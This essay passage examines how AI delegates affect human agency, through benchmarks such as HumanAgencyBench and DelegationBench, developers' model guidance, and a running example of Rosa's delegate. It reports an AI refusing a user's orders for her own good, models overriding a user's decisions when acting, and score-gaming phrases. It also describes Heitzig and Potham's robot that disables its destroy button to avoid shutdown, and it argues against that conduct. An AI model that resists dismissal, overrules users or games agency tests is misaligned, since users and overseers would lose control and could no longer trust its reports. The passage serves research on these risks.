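Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used a rougher version of empowerment to train language models that suggest code as someone types. When a programmer's next words are easy to predict, typing them gives her little influence over the program. They therefore trained the assistant to write the predictable part and then stop, leaving the next real choice to her. For training, they picked random points in attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems and used a language model to find how much of the text that followed was predictable enough to suggest.

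In tests where another AI model played the programmer, one assistant trained in this way more than doubled the share of problems solved at the first attempt, compared with the strongest alternative. In a study with 18 people, 78% said they would rather use the trained assistant than an untrained model limited to short suggestions. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained model, and people accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they accepted. The sample was small, everyone worked on competition-style problems, and the study didn't compare the assistant with other trained ones.

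Ellis and colleagues suggest that agents could likewise take actions a person would predictably take. This works for code because the predictable parts are mostly routine. Elsewhere, people's most predictable choices can be among their most important. Anyone who knows Rosa could predict that she will visit her father on his birthday, but nobody could guess which film she will watch on the train. A delegate following this rule would arrange the visit without asking her and let her choose the film.

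### Testing assistants for agency support

Researchers can list specific behaviours and test for them instead of deriving good behaviour from one quantity. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) defines human agency as people's capacity to "willfully shape their future by taking action in their environment". It tested 25 models on six behaviours, using 500 messages from simulated users for each behaviour.

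| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an odd value, such as caring about palindromes, that conflicts with ordinary benefits like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a passage | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the AI to make a major life decision and plans to act on the answer | 39.2% |
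| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance on a problem without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

Another AI model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply by deducting points from 10. In the learning tests, for example, a reply lost 7 points for giving a complete solution. Anthropic's models scored highest overall. They also scored highest on leaving important decisions to the user, with 59.5% compared with 17.8% for xAI's. But they scored lowest on respecting unusual values, with 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Scores could also fall sharply between generations. Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored around 90% on social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%.

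People disagree about what counts as supporting agency. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, o3 agreed with their average rating more closely than individual raters agreed with one another. Sturgeon and colleagues say developers shouldn't treat the scores as targets, and they acknowledge that some users may prefer models with lower scores. An experienced user who knows her request is vague, for example, may want a good guess instead of a question. A user's preference for less support doesn't show that it is good for her, since users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave higher ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. But the test of important decisions assumes people shouldn't rely on today's chatbots for such decisions after one brief exchange. That assumption would be much harder to defend for a delegate that had known Rosa for years and judged better than she did.

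In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) adapted criteria from HumanAgencyBench and applied them to ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. In simulated conversations of up to six turns, the models showed the helpful behaviours 72.7% of the time but avoided the harmful ones only 45.8%. The scoring differs too much from HumanAgencyBench's to show whether models have improved. Across all of ImpactBench, the models did worst at supporting learning.

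One conversation shows how an AI under pressure can go from helping a user decide to telling them what to do. A simulated user was choosing between a secure but stagnant job and a promising one that meant living further from family and friends. Terra began by asking questions and offering a way to compare the two. When the user became frustrated and demanded an answer, it told them to turn the new job down. When challenged, it conceded that it had sounded too certain and went back to discussing the trade-offs. The researchers had instructed the simulated user to be persistent, but real people can also be persistent when they are tired.

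An agent may also behave differently when it acts than when it gives advice. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared ten models' judgments about when an agent should ask its user with what the models did when carrying out the task. All ten asked less often when acting, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A delegate could therefore pass a written test about respecting Rosa's decisions and then make them for her. Scores for good judgment can also mislead. A crude keyword rule, which Pochampally wrote after seeing the test, agreed with human judges more often than eight of the models did, though it usually gave the same answer even when a change should have altered it. A delegate trained to score well on HumanAgencyBench might likewise learn to add "but it's your decision" to every recommendation.

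None of these tests follows a person over time. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) suggests watching for signs such as fewer attempts to do things independently, distress when the agent is unavailable, and repeated delegation of decisions the person could reasonably make. It adds that such measures need a baseline. Rosa's delegate would have to know how she managed before she started using it, and allow for people also doing less for themselves when they are ill or busy.

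### What developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance for their models. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude may voice concerns about a request but should then generally do as the person asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid encouraging excessive reliance. It considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. Claude shouldn't influence people in ways that bypass their reasoning, and Anthropic suggests that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

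The December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar rule against manipulation. The model mustn't steer users towards an agenda of its own, whether by psychological pressure or by leaving out relevant facts. The guidance on dependence concentrates on relationships, where the model should support people's ties to the wider world and not encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model. When it acts as an agent, it should stay within a scope the user has agreed to.

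Rosa's arrangement could satisfy both documents. She agreed to every permission, the delegate hides nothing, and she still sees her friends. Anthropic's test of reliance is broader because it depends on what she would endorse on reflection, but the delegate has to predict her answer, and two years of its company may have changed it. OpenAI's rule about scope is easier to apply but doesn't cover whether the scope has grown too wide. Three of the models in *DelegationBench* followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so if Rosa tells her delegate never to choose where she lives, it will probably obey. It is much less clear how it would handle an instruction to avoid unhealthy reliance.

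### When the delegate refuses for her own good

Suppose Rosa is exhausted and tells the delegate to choose a care home for her father without consulting her. A delegate trained to protect her agency might refuse, but it would then be overruling her decision in order to protect her right to decide. *ComBodied Agents* allows an agent to slow down, ask for confirmation or do less when this protects the user's long-term control, but a delegate could justify almost any refusal on those grounds.

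People refuse to help one another for similar reasons. A friend might decline to write Rosa's speech for her brother's wedding because it ought to come from her, and she could then write it herself or ask another friend. She has fewer alternatives if her delegate refuses to deal with a clinic that no longer answers its phone. The more Rosa depends on the delegate, the more its refusals work like orders. But a delegate trying to reduce her dependence would have the most reason to refuse when she depends on it most.

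A delegate that protected Rosa's power could have a reason to stop her from dismissing it. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button. In most versions of their model, the robot disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive the person of the robot's help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if the person's power depends too heavily on the robot. If Rosa could bring about 1,024 outcomes with her delegate and eight without it, dismissing it would reduce her power from 10 bits to 3. A delegate whose only goal was to preserve her power would therefore try to prevent the dismissal, and Rosa would lose the option that Oshana considers essential.

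Developers therefore shouldn't let the delegate weigh Rosa's right to dismiss it against her other options. They would have to train it to accept dismissal even when it expects her to have less power afterwards, and preferably put the off switch where the delegate can't reach it.

Unless Rosa is dismissing it, the delegate can object to an order without refusing it. It can tell her what she would be giving up, offer to teach her, or check that she meant the order. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the robot does best by asking her to confirm the order once and then obeying. One confirmation catches most slips, and a delegate that keeps asking after that is trying to change Rosa's mind.

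The delegate could still refuse some orders. Rosa can't waive the interests of her niece Clara, so the delegate needn't help her with something that would harm Clara. It could also refuse an order to ignore all her future orders. Refusing would leave Rosa as free as before, because she could still leave everything to the delegate one day at a time.

Harm to Rosa herself is a harder case. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to withhold the means of self-harm unless it thinks she most probably won't use them to hurt herself, because injury or death would remove her later options. Most people would want that during a suicidal crisis. But she would also lose later options if she refused a gruelling treatment after months of thought, or gave most of her savings to her brother. A measure of her future power doesn't distinguish a crisis from a settled decision. The delegate would have to consider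 whether she understood the choice and had held to it over time. If both were true, it should do as she asked.

The care home is an easier case, because the delegate can respect both Rosa's decision to delegate and her ability to reverse the choice. It picks a home and reserves a place with a deposit refundable for a month. Then it tells her in two lines that it prioritized being near her father's friends over a larger room, and that she can change the choice until the 30th.
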